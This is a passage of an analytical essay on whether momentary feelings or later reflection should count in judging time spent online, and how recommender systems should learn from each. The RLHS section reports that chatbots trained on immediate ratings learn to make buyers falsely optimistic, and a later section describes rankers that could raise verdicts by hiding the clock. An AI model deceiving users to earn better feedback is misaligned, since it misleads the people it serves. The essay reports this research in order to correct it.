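Philosophers have also objected that a life is more than the sum of its moments. Velleman (1991), in *Well-Being and Time*, compares a life that begins in misery and ends in success with one that begins in success and ends in misery. Even if every good or bad moment in one life had an equal in the other, most people would still think the improving life was better. Velleman argues that this is because later events change what earlier ones mean. A politician's years of struggle were worthwhile if they led to office, but unnecessary if the politician won the lottery and retired instead, even if the winnings brought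 as much happiness as the office would have.

One reply is that people can't really imagine the two lives as equal, perhaps because they assume that joys and miseries are more intense in maturity than in childhood. Velleman doubts this, because people would explain their preference by saying that it is better for a life to improve. Kahneman and Riis, by contrast, describe a 60-year-old woman who was much happier in her thirties than in her forties, or the reverse, and see no reason why the order should affect how good her life was.

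Velleman also thinks that timing alone matters little. He suspects that a politician who knew nothing else about his life would not mind whether his successful decade came in his thirties or his fifties. Velleman's examples include a story about how the good and bad times are connected, while the example of the 60-year-old woman gives only levels of happiness. The only remaining dispute is whether the story matters when it changes nobody's feelings. A more recent chapter, also called *Well-Being and Time*, argues that narrative should count only when it affects experience.

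Even if Velleman is right, the order of videos within a session may matter very little. He allows that a life with almost no narrative structure, such as one spent semiconscious and inactive, would be only as good as the sum of its moments. A series of unrelated clips has little more structure than that. But the session can still be part of a longer story. The same forty minutes of videos might be a rest after handing in a thesis or one of a hundred nights on which a student failed to write it. *Back to Kahneman* raises a similar difficulty for the theory of experienced utility, which requires episodes to be fully independent of others that might be combined with them, because such episodes may be hard to find.

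### The case for reflection

People who trust considered judgment start instead from the premise that each person should decide how much each part of their life counts. Many psychologists ask people how their lives are going, rather than scoring those lives against a fixed list of goods, because they consider each person the best judge. Alexandrova argues that adding up ratings breaks with this principle because it gives every minute equal weight, whether or not the person would. Someone who cares more about family than gardening may want an hour with their children to count for more than an equally pleasant hour of gardening.

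The argument also depends on the person being better informed later. To judge whether an hour was well spent, a person has to know what it displaced and what came of it, and needs enough attention to think about both. Someone absorbed in a feed usually lacks both the knowledge and the attention, but may have them the next day. If a person's own judgment has authority, their better-informed judgment should have more.

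In *What are you optimizing for?* (2021), Stray, Vendrov and colleagues draw on AI alignment, political philosophy and bioethics to conclude that, for recommender systems, "informed, deliberative, and perhaps retrospective" judgments are better than immediate ones. They note that many people say they watch more television than they endorse in retrospect.

The word "perhaps" matters because hindsight helps only if it brings information and careful thought. Stray and colleagues suggest showing people a summary of their recommendations and use over the past month, giving them time to reflect, and then asking how well it matches their goals. A person who does this is far better informed than someone who makes a snap judgment at one in the morning that their time online was wasted.

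Alexandrova gives examples of people who learn something they could not have known earlier. In one, borrowed from the philosopher Sumner, a woman is happy with her partner for years, then discovers that he was using her. Her ratings from those years would rightly be high. After the discovery, she might say that she had been happy but not doing well, or that she had been neither happy nor doing well. In another, a contented woman learns that her family and neighbours hid from her that she had far fewer chances of an education than other women. Alexandrova thinks a measure of well-being should let both women revise their judgments of the past, but does not think they have to.

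Time online seldom involves such revelations, but smaller ones work the same way. Someone who spent the evening watching videos might learn afterwards that a friend had been trying to ring them the whole time. That changes what they think of the evening, but not how they felt while watching.

### What hindsight can get wrong

The most direct objection is that a person judging later knows more about the consequences of the session but less about how it felt. Someone who has forgotten half the session can't weigh how that half felt. Alexandrova accepts a trade-off between accuracy about experience and accurate reflection, and suggests reducing it by giving people better conditions for judging. For some purposes, an interviewer could go through a person's earlier ratings with them and invite them to revise the total in light of their values. In the running example, the scroller would see that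 seven of the eight blocks were pleasant before deciding what the evening was worth.

Later judgment may also repeat a prevailing opinion. Kahneman and Riis cite a study by Oishi in which Japanese-American students reported lower well-being than white American students in retrospect, but equal well-being at the time. Across 18 rich Western countries, Kahneman and Riis found that average self-rated health had almost no correlation with adult life expectancy (−0.03) but a strong one with average life satisfaction (0.85). The French, for example, rate their health much lower than Americans do, yet live about three years longer. Kahneman and Riis wonder whether people in some countries evaluate everything more gloomily than people in others.

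Life expectancy is only one measure of health, and these judgments are about whole lives rather than single evenings. Still, if complaining about health can be a national habit, complaining about phones can be too.

However, the origin of a belief doesn't show that it is wrong. People learn most of their values from others, including values they would defend after long thought. Alexandrova describes someone who is delighted when a rival fails and later feels ashamed. That person also learned somewhere that gloating is bad, but few people would tell them to ignore the shame. A defender of reflection can reasonably ask whether the person still accepts the standard after thinking about it and knowing the facts. This can be hard to establish. Alexandrova also imagines women brought up to think education unnecessary, who reflect carefully on their lives and find nothing wrong.

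The hardest problem for this view is timing. If considered judgment has authority, we need to know which judgment counts, because a person's answer can change between the next morning, a year later and a college reunion. As with the students' winter breaks, it is better to prefer the judgment based on more of the relevant information than the latest one, since the person may have forgotten more by then without learning anything. But this rule can't choose between two equally well-informed judgments that differ because the person's values have changed. Someone may care more about sleep at 45 than they did at 25, and it isn't obvious that their later values should settle what was good for them at 25.

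People also sometimes defend the later judgment by saying that memories are all anyone keeps. An Association for Psychological Science article quotes researchers who concluded that people may go on holiday partly because they will enjoy the anticipation and the memory for longer than the trip. But the pleasure of remembering is itself a feeling, so the sum of feelings already includes it. If the forty-minute session, worth 70, later gives the person ten minutes of amusement at 2 a minute, it produces 90 in all. People also look back less than they expect to, according to *Forgetting to remember our experiences*. They still want to reminisce, but as an experience becomes less prominent in their minds, they forget to.

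### Why predicting choice does not settle the question

Remembered enjoyment has the advantage of predicting what people want to do next. Wirtz, Kruger and colleagues (2003), in *What to Do on Spring Break?*, asked students how much they expected to enjoy a spring break, how they felt during it and how they remembered it afterwards. Only remembered enjoyment directly predicted whether they wanted to take a similar break again. According to The Psychologist, the study included 41 students, so its estimates are imprecise. The holiday itself may still have influenced what students wanted indirectly, by shaping how they remembered it.

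People act on remembered enjoyment because they have little else to act on, so their choices don't show that it reveals what is really good for them. When they decide whether to repeat something, the earlier feelings are gone, and any error in the memory affects the choice. The man with amnesia is the extreme case, since he has no preference between his two toasters although one of them still hurts him. Wirtz and colleagues conclude only that reports made at the time may be better for estimating the experience, and later reports better for predicting choices.

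Using choice as the test of a person's interests would also have an odd result for regret. If someone wishes every morning that they had gone to bed, but opens the app again every night, the test would discount their regret because they keep acting against it. And if the best predictor of behaviour were the best guide to a person's interests, habit would be a better guide than either enjoyment or regret.

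### Each judgment as evidence about a part

The alternative is that neither judgment always prevails, because a person's good has several parts, including how their time feels and how well it serves the people and aims they care about. Reports made at the time are good evidence about the feelings, while considered judgments made later are better evidence about how the time fitted with the rest of the person's life. Neither can correct the other on a subject it doesn't cover, so neither is enough to settle whether the time served the person's interests overall.

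Kahneman himself moved toward this view. As Alexandrova documents, he wrote in 1999 that policy should aim to raise measures of felt well-being rather than satisfaction, but a year later he called felt well-being only one constituent of a good life. By 2005, he and Riis had explicitly dropped his earlier position that people's evaluations of their lives were just flawed measurements of how they felt. They argued for taking these evaluations seriously because people base decisions on them and care deeply about the story of their lives. They still thought it a mistake to rely on evaluations alone, and they offered no general answer for cases where evaluations and felt well-being conflict.

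Kahneman and Riis describe a survey that asked 1,018 working women in Texas to reconstruct the previous day and to evaluate their lives. The two kinds of answer correlated at only 0.38, so neither is a good substitute for the other. Income had a correlation of 0.20 with life satisfaction but only 0.05 with enjoyment during the day. The two measures would therefore give different impressions of whether a pay rise would be good for these women, and neither impression would be a mistake.

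Velleman reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. He argues that a life is more than the sum of its moments, but denies that the view from the whole life overrides the view from each moment. People live one moment at a time and also lead a life that extends over years, and he thinks they have real interests in both respects. In his view, a purely financial judgment of someone's life should give way to a fuller one because looking at life only in terms of money is optional, whereas nobody can opt out of living in the present. The momentary interests he describes cover more than feelings, however, so ratings of pleasure are evidence about only some of them.

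The philosophical debate about the cold-water experiment supports the same approach. Beardman (2000), in *The choice between current and retrospective evaluations of pain*, rejects Broome's explanation of why it is wrong to add pain for the sake of a better ending, and questions whether it is always wrong. She offers several other interpretations of why people preferred the longer trial, and argues that each brings in a different value for deciding whether others should respect that preference. Gustafson (2000), in *Our choice between actual and remembered pain and our flawed preferences*, agrees with her that the results don't necessarily show that people are irrational, and adds reasons from research on pain. Perrett (1999), in an article also titled *Preferring more pain to less*, thinks the experiments pose no serious ethical dilemma.

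Suppose one participant chose the longer trial because they believed it had hurt less in total. Their own ratings would show that they were wrong. Suppose another knew it had hurt more but wanted to leave the laboratory with a milder memory. The ratings would give this participant no reason to change their mind, so an onlooker should give their choice more respect. The same distinction applies to "I wish I had stopped sooner", which could express a mistaken belief that the session was unpleasant or a correct belief about lost sleep.

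This view gives limited guidance when the parts conflict, though Alexandrova suggests that the purpose of the inquiry often helps. When a hospital wants to make colonoscopies less unpleasant, the patients' pain at the time may be all that matters. In the courts, fairness matters, not the participants' enjoyment. When a government considers hiring more social workers to support disabled people, feelings count alongside dignity and independence. An evening online is most like the last example, because both the fun and the person's other aims matter.

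Someone has to weigh the enjoyment of time online against its other effects, and the obvious candidate is the person, thinking it over later. That gives later reflection a strong claim to decide how much the enjoyment mattered, but not how much there was. A person can reasonably conclude that forty minutes of fun was not worth a bad morning, but reflection can't make it true that the forty minutes were no fun. Feelings at the time therefore have a strong claim to be one of the things weighed. This approach seems more defensible than giving either kind of judgment authority over everything, though it doesn't settle how to weigh things when a person's priorities change over the years.

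### Four cases

The three positions often agree about ordinary evenings online, but they disagree when a person has forgotten the session, when its value lies in something other than how it felt, or when the person later judges it by a doubtful standard.

| Case | Feelings have authority | Later judgment has authority | Each is evidence about a part |
|---|---|---|---|
| An enjoyed hour, since forgotten | Good | No judgment, or "nothing much" | Good, because forgetting is not evidence against it |
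| A dull hour that helped a friend | Bad for the helper, unless it brings pleasure later | Worthwhile | Dull and worthwhile |
| A harmless game, then guilt learned from others | Good, minus the unpleasant guilt | A waste, if the person still accepts the standard after thinking about it | Fun, with a standard that needs checking |
| An absorbing evening that cost sleep | Pleasant, but worse than sleeping | "I should have gone to bed" | Pleasant, but probably the worse choice |

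Suppose the forgotten hour was worth 2 a minute, or 120 in total, and displaced nothing. If a shock harms the man even though he forgets it, an hour's pleasure should benefit a person even if they forget it. Someone who later says the hour was "nothing much" has no information about it, so their judgment gives no reason to discount the 120. A defender of reflection can accept this and require that the judgment be informed, since a person who saw their own ratings would probably agree that the hour was good, but then all the information behind the judgment would come from the ratings.

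A dull but worthwhile hour is the hardest case for anyone who relies on feelings alone. Someone might spend an hour on a video call helping a friend with a job application and rate each minute −1, for a total of −60. If the friend gets the job and the helper feels pleased about it for half an hour, at +2 a minute, the total rises to zero. But the hour would seem worthwhile even if the helper never heard the result and the total stayed at −60.

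A defender of experience can reasonably say that the benefit went to the friend, so the hour was a kind thing to do but not good for the helper. Velleman notes that on some theories people have interests that do not bear on their own welfare. Whether the hour was in the helper's interests then depends on whether a friend's success is part of a person's own good, which cannot be settled from either set of reports. The reports do show that it would be a mistake to remember the hour as fun because it turned out well.

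For the harmless game, suppose the person had nothing else to do and plays for half an hour at 3 a minute, for a total of 90. Afterwards they feel guilty for fifteen minutes at −2, because their family always called games idle, and the total falls to 60. Anyone who counts feelings will attribute the missing 30 to the guilt, not the game. For someone who trusts reflection, the reason for the guilt matters. If the person thinks the game took time from something important, they have the facts wrong, and informed reflection should remove the guilt. If they know that it displaced nothing and still believe that adults should not spend time this way, the belief may be one of their own values by now, wherever it came from and even though they enjoyed the game. An outsider can ask them to reconsider it but can't refute it with a log of their evening.

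In the running example of the absorbing evening, sleep would have been worth 10 rating-minutes more than the session. When the ratings cover the next day as well as the session, they support the judgment on reflection that the person should have gone to bed. Feelings and reflection appear to conflict only if the next day's feelings are left out.

They could still disagree if the evening had some value besides pleasure. Suppose the person had spent it talking online with a sister who lives abroad, and had given the same ratings. They might judge the conversation worth more than the missing 10 rating-minutes, and stay up without regret. Velleman would add that the value of some goods of this kind can't be converted into minutes of pleasure. If the person would have lain awake anyway, regret about staying up is mistaken even if they reached it after careful thought.

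## How should a system that learns preferences use these judgments?

A recommender system can't ask people to think carefully about every evening online, so it usually has to act on clicks, ratings or short survey answers. *Preference learning* means inferring what people want from feedback like this. Ratings made during use and later verdicts measure different things, so it is more useful to split the later verdict into parts and decide what to do with each than to simply average the two.

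### The parts of a verdict

A simple model treats a retrospective verdict V as a sum:

V = F − C − B + S + e

Each term is in points on the same seven-point scale. F is the remembered feeling, and C is the opportunity cost as the person sees it. B is a penalty from believing this kind of activity is wasteful. S is the effect of reporting, such as the wish to give an approved answer, and can be positive or negative. The last term, e, is random variation between answers.

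The terms are less separate in practice. A belief that leisure is wasteful may reduce enjoyment during the session, as Tonietto and colleagues think happened with the cat video. That loss belongs in F, and B covers only what the belief subtracts afterwards. A sum also wrongly implies that enough fun can make up for any loss. Someone who missed a funeral while watching videos would not feel better about missing it if the videos had been funnier.

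Which terms a designer should keep depends on what represents a person's interests.

| Term | If feelings have authority | If considered judgment has authority | If each is evidence about a part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remembered feeling (F) | Replace with ratings made during use | Keep, after showing the person those ratings | Replace with ratings made during use |
| Opportunity cost (C) | Keep, counting only lost feelings | Keep, counting whatever the person values | Keep, counting both |
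| Belief penalty (B) | Drop | Keep if the person still holds the belief after informed thought | Ask the person about it |
| Reporting effect (S) | Drop | Drop | Drop |
| Noise (e) | Average out | Average out | Average out |

All three views include opportunity cost in some form, so a designer can conclude that a system should take lost sleep into account without settling the philosophical dispute. The views differ mainly on the belief penalty.

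A system cannot separate these terms using verdicts alone. A verdict of 3.5 could come from a session that felt like a 6, with 1 point subtracted for its downsides and 1.5 for the belief penalty. It could also come from a session that felt like a 6, with 2.5 subtracted for its downsides, or from one that felt like a 3.5, with nothing subtracted. The best response might be to leave the feed alone in the first case, suggest stopping sooner in the second and find better videos in the third.

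Collecting more verdicts removes only the noise. If B and S were both half a point higher, every verdict would stay the same, so the system couldn't work out the right values from any number of verdicts. Ratings made during use help estimate F, but subtracting them from the verdict still leaves C, B and S mixed together, along with any memory error.

### A game and a news article

Suppose a person spends twenty minutes on a game one afternoon and twenty minutes on a news article the next. They rate both 6 during use and remember them accurately. Each displaces a walk, which subtracts 1 point. The person thinks of games as idle, which takes 1.5 points off their verdict on any game. At midnight, the same activities displace sleep, which subtracts 3 points. The reporting effect is zero.

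| Activity | Rating during use | Opportunity cost | Belief penalty | Later verdict | Verdict without the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game, afternoon | 6 | 1 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 5 |
| News, afternoon | 6 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Game, midnight | 6 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| News, midnight | 6 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

A *ranker* is software that orders items by a predicted score. If it learns from later verdicts, it will put the news article above the game at either hour, although the two were equally enjoyable and displaced the same thing. Even a game with a perfect rating of 7 during use would get a verdict of only 4.5 in the afternoon and rank below the article.

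More data would make this result more consistent. If the noise in each verdict has a standard deviation of 2 points, a ranker with one verdict on each will score the game above the news about 30% of the time. With 25 verdicts on each, the game's average will be higher only about 0.4% of the time.

Showing a person fewer games is a mistake if, after thinking about it, they would no longer believe games are a waste of time, because they lose a pastime they enjoy. If they would still believe it, they may be glad to see fewer games. The person's judgments would be the same in both cases, so they don't show whether the ranker is making a mistake.

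Ratings of news may also be inflated. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) reports that young adults distinguished between news that draws engagement and news that an ideal feed should prioritise, and that their answers partly reflected concerns about what other people should see. A high score for a news article may therefore reflect a view about what is good for society, which is weak evidence that reading it was the best use of that person's time. Participants also judged the balance of the whole feed rather than each post separately, so a ranker that scores one article at a time could miss some of what they cared about.

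A ranker that learns from ratings made during use avoids the belief penalty in this example, because those ratings are 6 in every row. But it also treats midnight use the same as afternoon use, because its data doesn't reflect the lost sleep.

The later verdicts do reflect the lost sleep, because both are 2 points lower at midnight. But a ranker that only chooses between the game and the article can't use this information, because both lose 3 points at midnight and the loss cancels out in the comparison. To take sleep into account, the system needs another option, such as suggesting that the person stop.

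### What goes wrong when a system optimises each signal

Optimising a signal can change what it measures. Stray and colleagues give the example of a platform that switches from maximising clicks to maximising time in the app. The switch may reduce misleading headlines but increase addiction. Ratings and verdicts have similar problems.

A system that maximises ratings given just after a session can do well by arranging a good ending, if those ratings follow the peak-end rule. Suppose a session has seven five-minute blocks rated 0 and a final block rated 5, on the earlier scale from −5 to 5. Its peak-end score is 5, although it contains only 25 rating-minutes of pleasure. A session of the same length rated 3 throughout contains 120 rating-minutes but scores 3. A system that could predict when someone was about to leave might learn to save its best video for that moment, which could also persuade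 them to stay.

A system that maximised next-morning verdicts would reward content that only looks productive. A developer could rename the game "brain training" and perhaps escape the 1.5-point penalty without changing anything else. The same video clips might earn better verdicts if presented as "five lessons from history". This could happen without anyone planning it, because the ranker would promote whatever received higher scores.

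A system could also raise verdicts by making the downsides of time online harder to notice. If the person thinks the midnight game lasted ten minutes instead of twenty, they might subtract 1.5 points for lost sleep instead of 3. Hiding the clock could therefore raise their verdict from 1.5 to 3 and look like an improvement, even though they would get no more sleep.

A system that maximises the total of ratings made during use has an incentive to keep the person online for as long as those ratings stay above zero. In the forty-minute session, sleep was worth 2 a minute. A feed that kept the person at a mild 1 all night would add 60 rating-minutes to its total every hour while displacing sleep worth 120.

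### Learning from what people do

Many platforms treat time spent as evidence of what people want. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) argues that this evidence can mislead even a company that only wants to make its users happy. It compares the company to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps because a guest keeps emptying it. The guest may love crisps, or may be hoping that the host will take the bowl away.

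Kleinberg and his co-authors model each user as having a thoughtful side and an impulsive side. After each item, the thoughtful side still wants more with probability q. With probability p, the item appeals to the impulsive side, and the user goes on to the next one whether or not the thoughtful side wants to. They call p the content's "moreishness". Each item the thoughtful side wants is worth v on average, and the time spent viewing any item would be worth W if spent elsewhere.

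On average, the user wants 1/(1 − q) items and views p/(1 − p) more. The expected net value of a visit is therefore (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p), and the user visits only if this is positive. The table gives this value for v = 2 and W = 1.

| Feed | q | p | Items wanted | Extra items | Items viewed | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
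| More moreish still | 0.8 | 5/6 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The last two feeds both produce sessions of ten items, but one is worth nothing to the user and the other is worth 10, so a system can't distinguish them by session length. If the company keeps making its feed more moreish, sessions get longer until the net value reaches zero, and any further increase in moreishness makes the user quit abruptly.

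Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using surveys to find out which kind of feed a platform has. If people report less value as sessions get longer, the feed is probably too moreish. The platform could also estimate p by asking people how long they wanted to stay and comparing this with how long they stayed.

They warn against simply minimising unwanted time, since a user who never visits has none. Better content may also be more moreish. For example, suppose q = 0.8 and W = 1. A dull feed with v = 1.2 and p = 0 has a net value of 1 and no unwanted viewing. A livelier feed with v = 1.6 and p = 0.5 has a net value of 2, even though it leads to one unwanted item per visit.

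The model treats the preferences of a person's thoughtful side, rather than the impulsive side, as the real ones. It also assumes that people can predict whether a visit will be worthwhile. When the researchers use surveys, they treat the answers as estimates of value that may contain noise, but they leave out what this report calls B and S. A belief penalty of the same size for every session would not change how reported value varies with length. But if people believe that long sessions are especially wasteful, their answers could make a good feed look bad.

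They also suggest a test that needs no survey, in which the platform could prompt people to take breaks and see how many leave. If many do, that would suggest impulse had been keeping them there, although some might leave because the interruption annoyed them.

Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, look instead at when people come back. They assume that content people value keeps drawing them back for a long time, while content that merely tempts them has a brief effect. In their model, the rate of visits at any moment is

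μ + Σ [a₁b₁e^(−b₁d) + a₂b₂e^(−b₂d)]

The sum covers all past visits, d is the time since each one, and μ is the rate of visits that would happen anyway. The first part in brackets is the effect of impulse and the second is the effect of value. Each a is the average number of extra visits that a visit directly triggers through that effect, and each b is the rate at which the effect fades. In most of the simulations, b₁ was 4 and b₂ was 1, so after one unit of time the impulse effect had fallen to about 2% of its initial strength and the value effect to about 37%.

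Agarwal and colleagues prove that enough data can separate the two effects if they fade at different rates and certain other conditions hold. In simulations, choosing items by estimated value gave users the highest possible score. Choosing them by a mixture of value and impulse gave about half that score when the two conflicted even slightly. When both effects faded at the same rate, the method could not reliably tell them apart. The simulated users behaved as the model assumes, so these results do not show that real people behave that way.

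The researchers do not model long-term addiction, so someone who regrets every session but returns every night could appear to get lasting value. Their proof also assumes that what people see does not depend on when they visited before, but a real feed may adapt to a person's history. They note that maximising daily users could also reward impulsive visits.

Return visits avoid the reporting effect because nobody has to answer a question, but they don't necessarily avoid the belief penalty. A person who thinks games are a waste of time may delete one they enjoyed, and the system would infer that the game had little value.

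### Learning from what people say

The timing of a rating matters even when people are asked only about quality. Bollen, Graus and Willemsen found in 2012 that people gave lower ratings the longer ago they had experienced an item. A system that doesn't correct for this will underrate a film someone saw last year relative to an equally good one they saw last night. An app has a record of when a person watched its own videos, so it could adjust for the delay.

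Asking during the video avoids most of the delay. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in use at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, with a survey question based on the theory of experienced utility. After at least seven seconds or half of a video, some viewers are asked "Are you satisfied with this video?" and can answer "satisfied", "dissatisfied" or "uncertain". The question appears on about 0.5% of views, and fewer than 2% of those lead to a response, so there is fewer than one answer per 10,000 views.

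Clicks and viewing times far outnumber these answers and would swamp them in ordinary training. Li and colleagues therefore train a separate part of the model on the answers, then use it to adjust the main ranker to favour videos likely to satisfy people. In tests on the live platform, this improved the company's measures of satisfaction.

In a check on the question, people who said they were satisfied also engaged more with the video than they usually did. This suggests that the answers are meaningful, but it can't show that they add information beyond engagement. A person can be satisfied with a video at one in the morning and still need to sleep.

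According to PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026), Meta asks randomly chosen users of Facebook Reels, its short-video feed, a different question: "How well does this video match your interests?" They answer on a five-point scale. "Interests" here means the subjects a person likes, not what is good for them, and the question doesn't mention anything else they could be doing. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports that the resulting model increased engagement, retention and satisfaction. A system could produce all three results by finding more interesting videos, even if it also kept people up later.

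Other researchers ask people what they would like their feed to contain. In *Compass*, Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) built a browser extension for YouTube Shorts in which people write preferences such as "see more scientific fun facts" or "avoid video games". As they browse, the extension occasionally prompts them to say whether a video fits a preference, or suggests a new preference based on their behaviour. It adds and removes videos directly, and imitates viewing behaviour to steer YouTube's recommendations.

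In a ten-day trial with 15 people, one group used this version and the other had to update their preferences without prompts. The prompted group refined their preferences 11.5 times on average, compared with 0.14 times in the other group. In the prompted group, videos people wanted to see made up 49.3% of their feeds and 58.7% of their viewing time, compared with 20.3% and 21.0% in the other group. The two groups found their versions about equally easy to use.

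The trial shows that regular prompts can bring a feed closer to what people ask for. It is weaker evidence that people spent their time better, since a feed full of videos they wanted can still take time from sleep. A request can also contain a belief penalty. Barua and colleagues illustrate their system with an imaginary user who adds a preference to avoid video games after noticing how much they draw her in. Her request might reflect the loss of time she needed, or just a belief that games are idle.

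### Asking after the outcome

Hindsight can correct errors that immediate ratings miss, as a study of shopping chatbots shows. Developers often train language models on people's ratings of the models' answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that this can reward a chatbot for making people too optimistic. Someone who needs a television with 8K resolution may be pleased to hear that a cheap one has it, and discover only after buying it that it doesn't.

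The researchers therefore simulated the purchase and its outcome before collecting the feedback. The chatbot's claims could influence the choice of television but not whether that television had 8K resolution, so false promises no longer earned better ratings. During training, a larger language model replaced the human judges.

The researchers then tested the trained chatbots with 200 people, who rated the service from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirements. Buyers could also return the item, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

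| Result | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost identical, so no one could have told from them that one chatbot was much worse. Before asking people about the previous evening, a feed could similarly tell them how much they slept, which might correct their estimate of C. This would not remove B, because someone who considers games idle can learn exactly how well they slept and still take off 1.5 points.

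Shopping also has a clearer standard than leisure. Whether a television has 8K resolution is a matter of fact, but no such fact settles whether an evening was wasted. And people in the study who bought nothing received no further information, so they could not find out that they had missed a good television. A feed that counted regret about scrolling but not about missed fun would learn to be too restrictive.

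*Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) proposes minimising the loss a person suffers when the option they chose turns out worse than one they gave up. This measures the user's loss from following a recommendation, whereas "regret" in recommendation algorithms usually means the platform's total loss from poor choices about when to try new options and when to stick with familiar ones. To apply the proposal to a feed, a system would need to know what the person would otherwise have done and how good that would have been.

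Predicted regret could instead determine when an app intervenes. Ahmed and colleagues suggest warning people before sessions they are likely to regret, but the predictions were not yet reliable enough for every user. Adding heart rate and other smartwatch data barely improved them. Only five of the 19 people with enough watch data had predictions that met the researchers' standard for use. The regret ratings also include any belief penalty, so a warning might discourage someone from playing a harmless game.

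### Measuring the terms separately

A platform could estimate most of the terms by randomly varying what it asks, when it asks and what it tells people first. It should ask about each session only once, as in the direct test of enjoyment and regret proposed earlier.

| Part of the design | What to compare | What it identifies |
|---|---|---|
| Specific questions about feeling, alternatives and beliefs | Answers to each question | First estimates of F, C and B |
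| Prompts at random moments during some sessions | Ratings during use and remembered feeling | The error of memory in F |
| Random delays of ten minutes, one day or one month | Answers to the same question at each delay | How F and C change over time |
| Logged time shown to a random half | Verdicts with and without the log | The part of C that people miss by misjudging length |
| A named alternative ("compared with what?") | Verdicts when the alternative is sleep, television or nothing | C |

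The specific questions could be "How did the session feel?", "What would you have done instead, and would it have been better?" and "Is time spent on games usually wasted?" The last question identifies people who believe games are usually a waste of time, but they may differ from other people in other ways. A better test of B would describe the same puzzle to some people as a game and to others as a memory exercise. Both groups should feel about the same during the puzzle and give up about equally good alternatives, so a difference in their verdicts would mostly come from the label.

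Showing people the logged time also suggests to them that time is what matters. The platform could show the other half a different fact, such as the number of videos they watched, to check whether any reminder makes people judge more harshly.

Asking people to name an alternative measures only what they think they gave up. To measure what they actually gave up, the app could offer to close after twenty minutes on randomly chosen evenings, then ask people how they felt the next day. Some people would decline, so researchers should compare all evenings with an offer, accepted or not, to all evenings without one. Counting only the accepted offers would mix the effect of stopping with the effect of whatever made people willing to stop.

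None of the five parts in the table isolates the reporting effect, but a system could estimate it by asking a random group to answer anonymously. In the afternoon example, suppose the game felt like a 6, had a downside of 1 point and received an average verdict of 3.5 from people who gave their names. If anonymous verdicts averaged 3.8, the reporting effect would be −0.3 and the belief penalty would be 1.2 instead of 1.5. Anonymity may not remove the whole reporting effect, so 0.3 would be a minimum estimate of its size.

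Small studies can't measure differences of this size. If verdicts have a standard deviation of 2 points, researchers would need about 700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 points. At Kuaishou's response rate, getting 1,400 answers would take more than 14 million views. That is a small number for a large platform. YouTube Shorts averages 200 billion views a day, according to Barua and colleagues. But the few people who answer may not be typical, and those too tired to respond may have lost the most sleep.

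A system that estimates these terms separately could use each for a different decision. It could use ratings made during use to choose between videos, and opportunity cost to decide when to suggest stopping. It could ask the person about the belief penalty instead of applying it silently: "You enjoy this game but often call it a waste of time. Would you like to see it less?" In the example, the game and the article would rank equally until the person answered. At midnight, the system would suggest stopping before it showed either.
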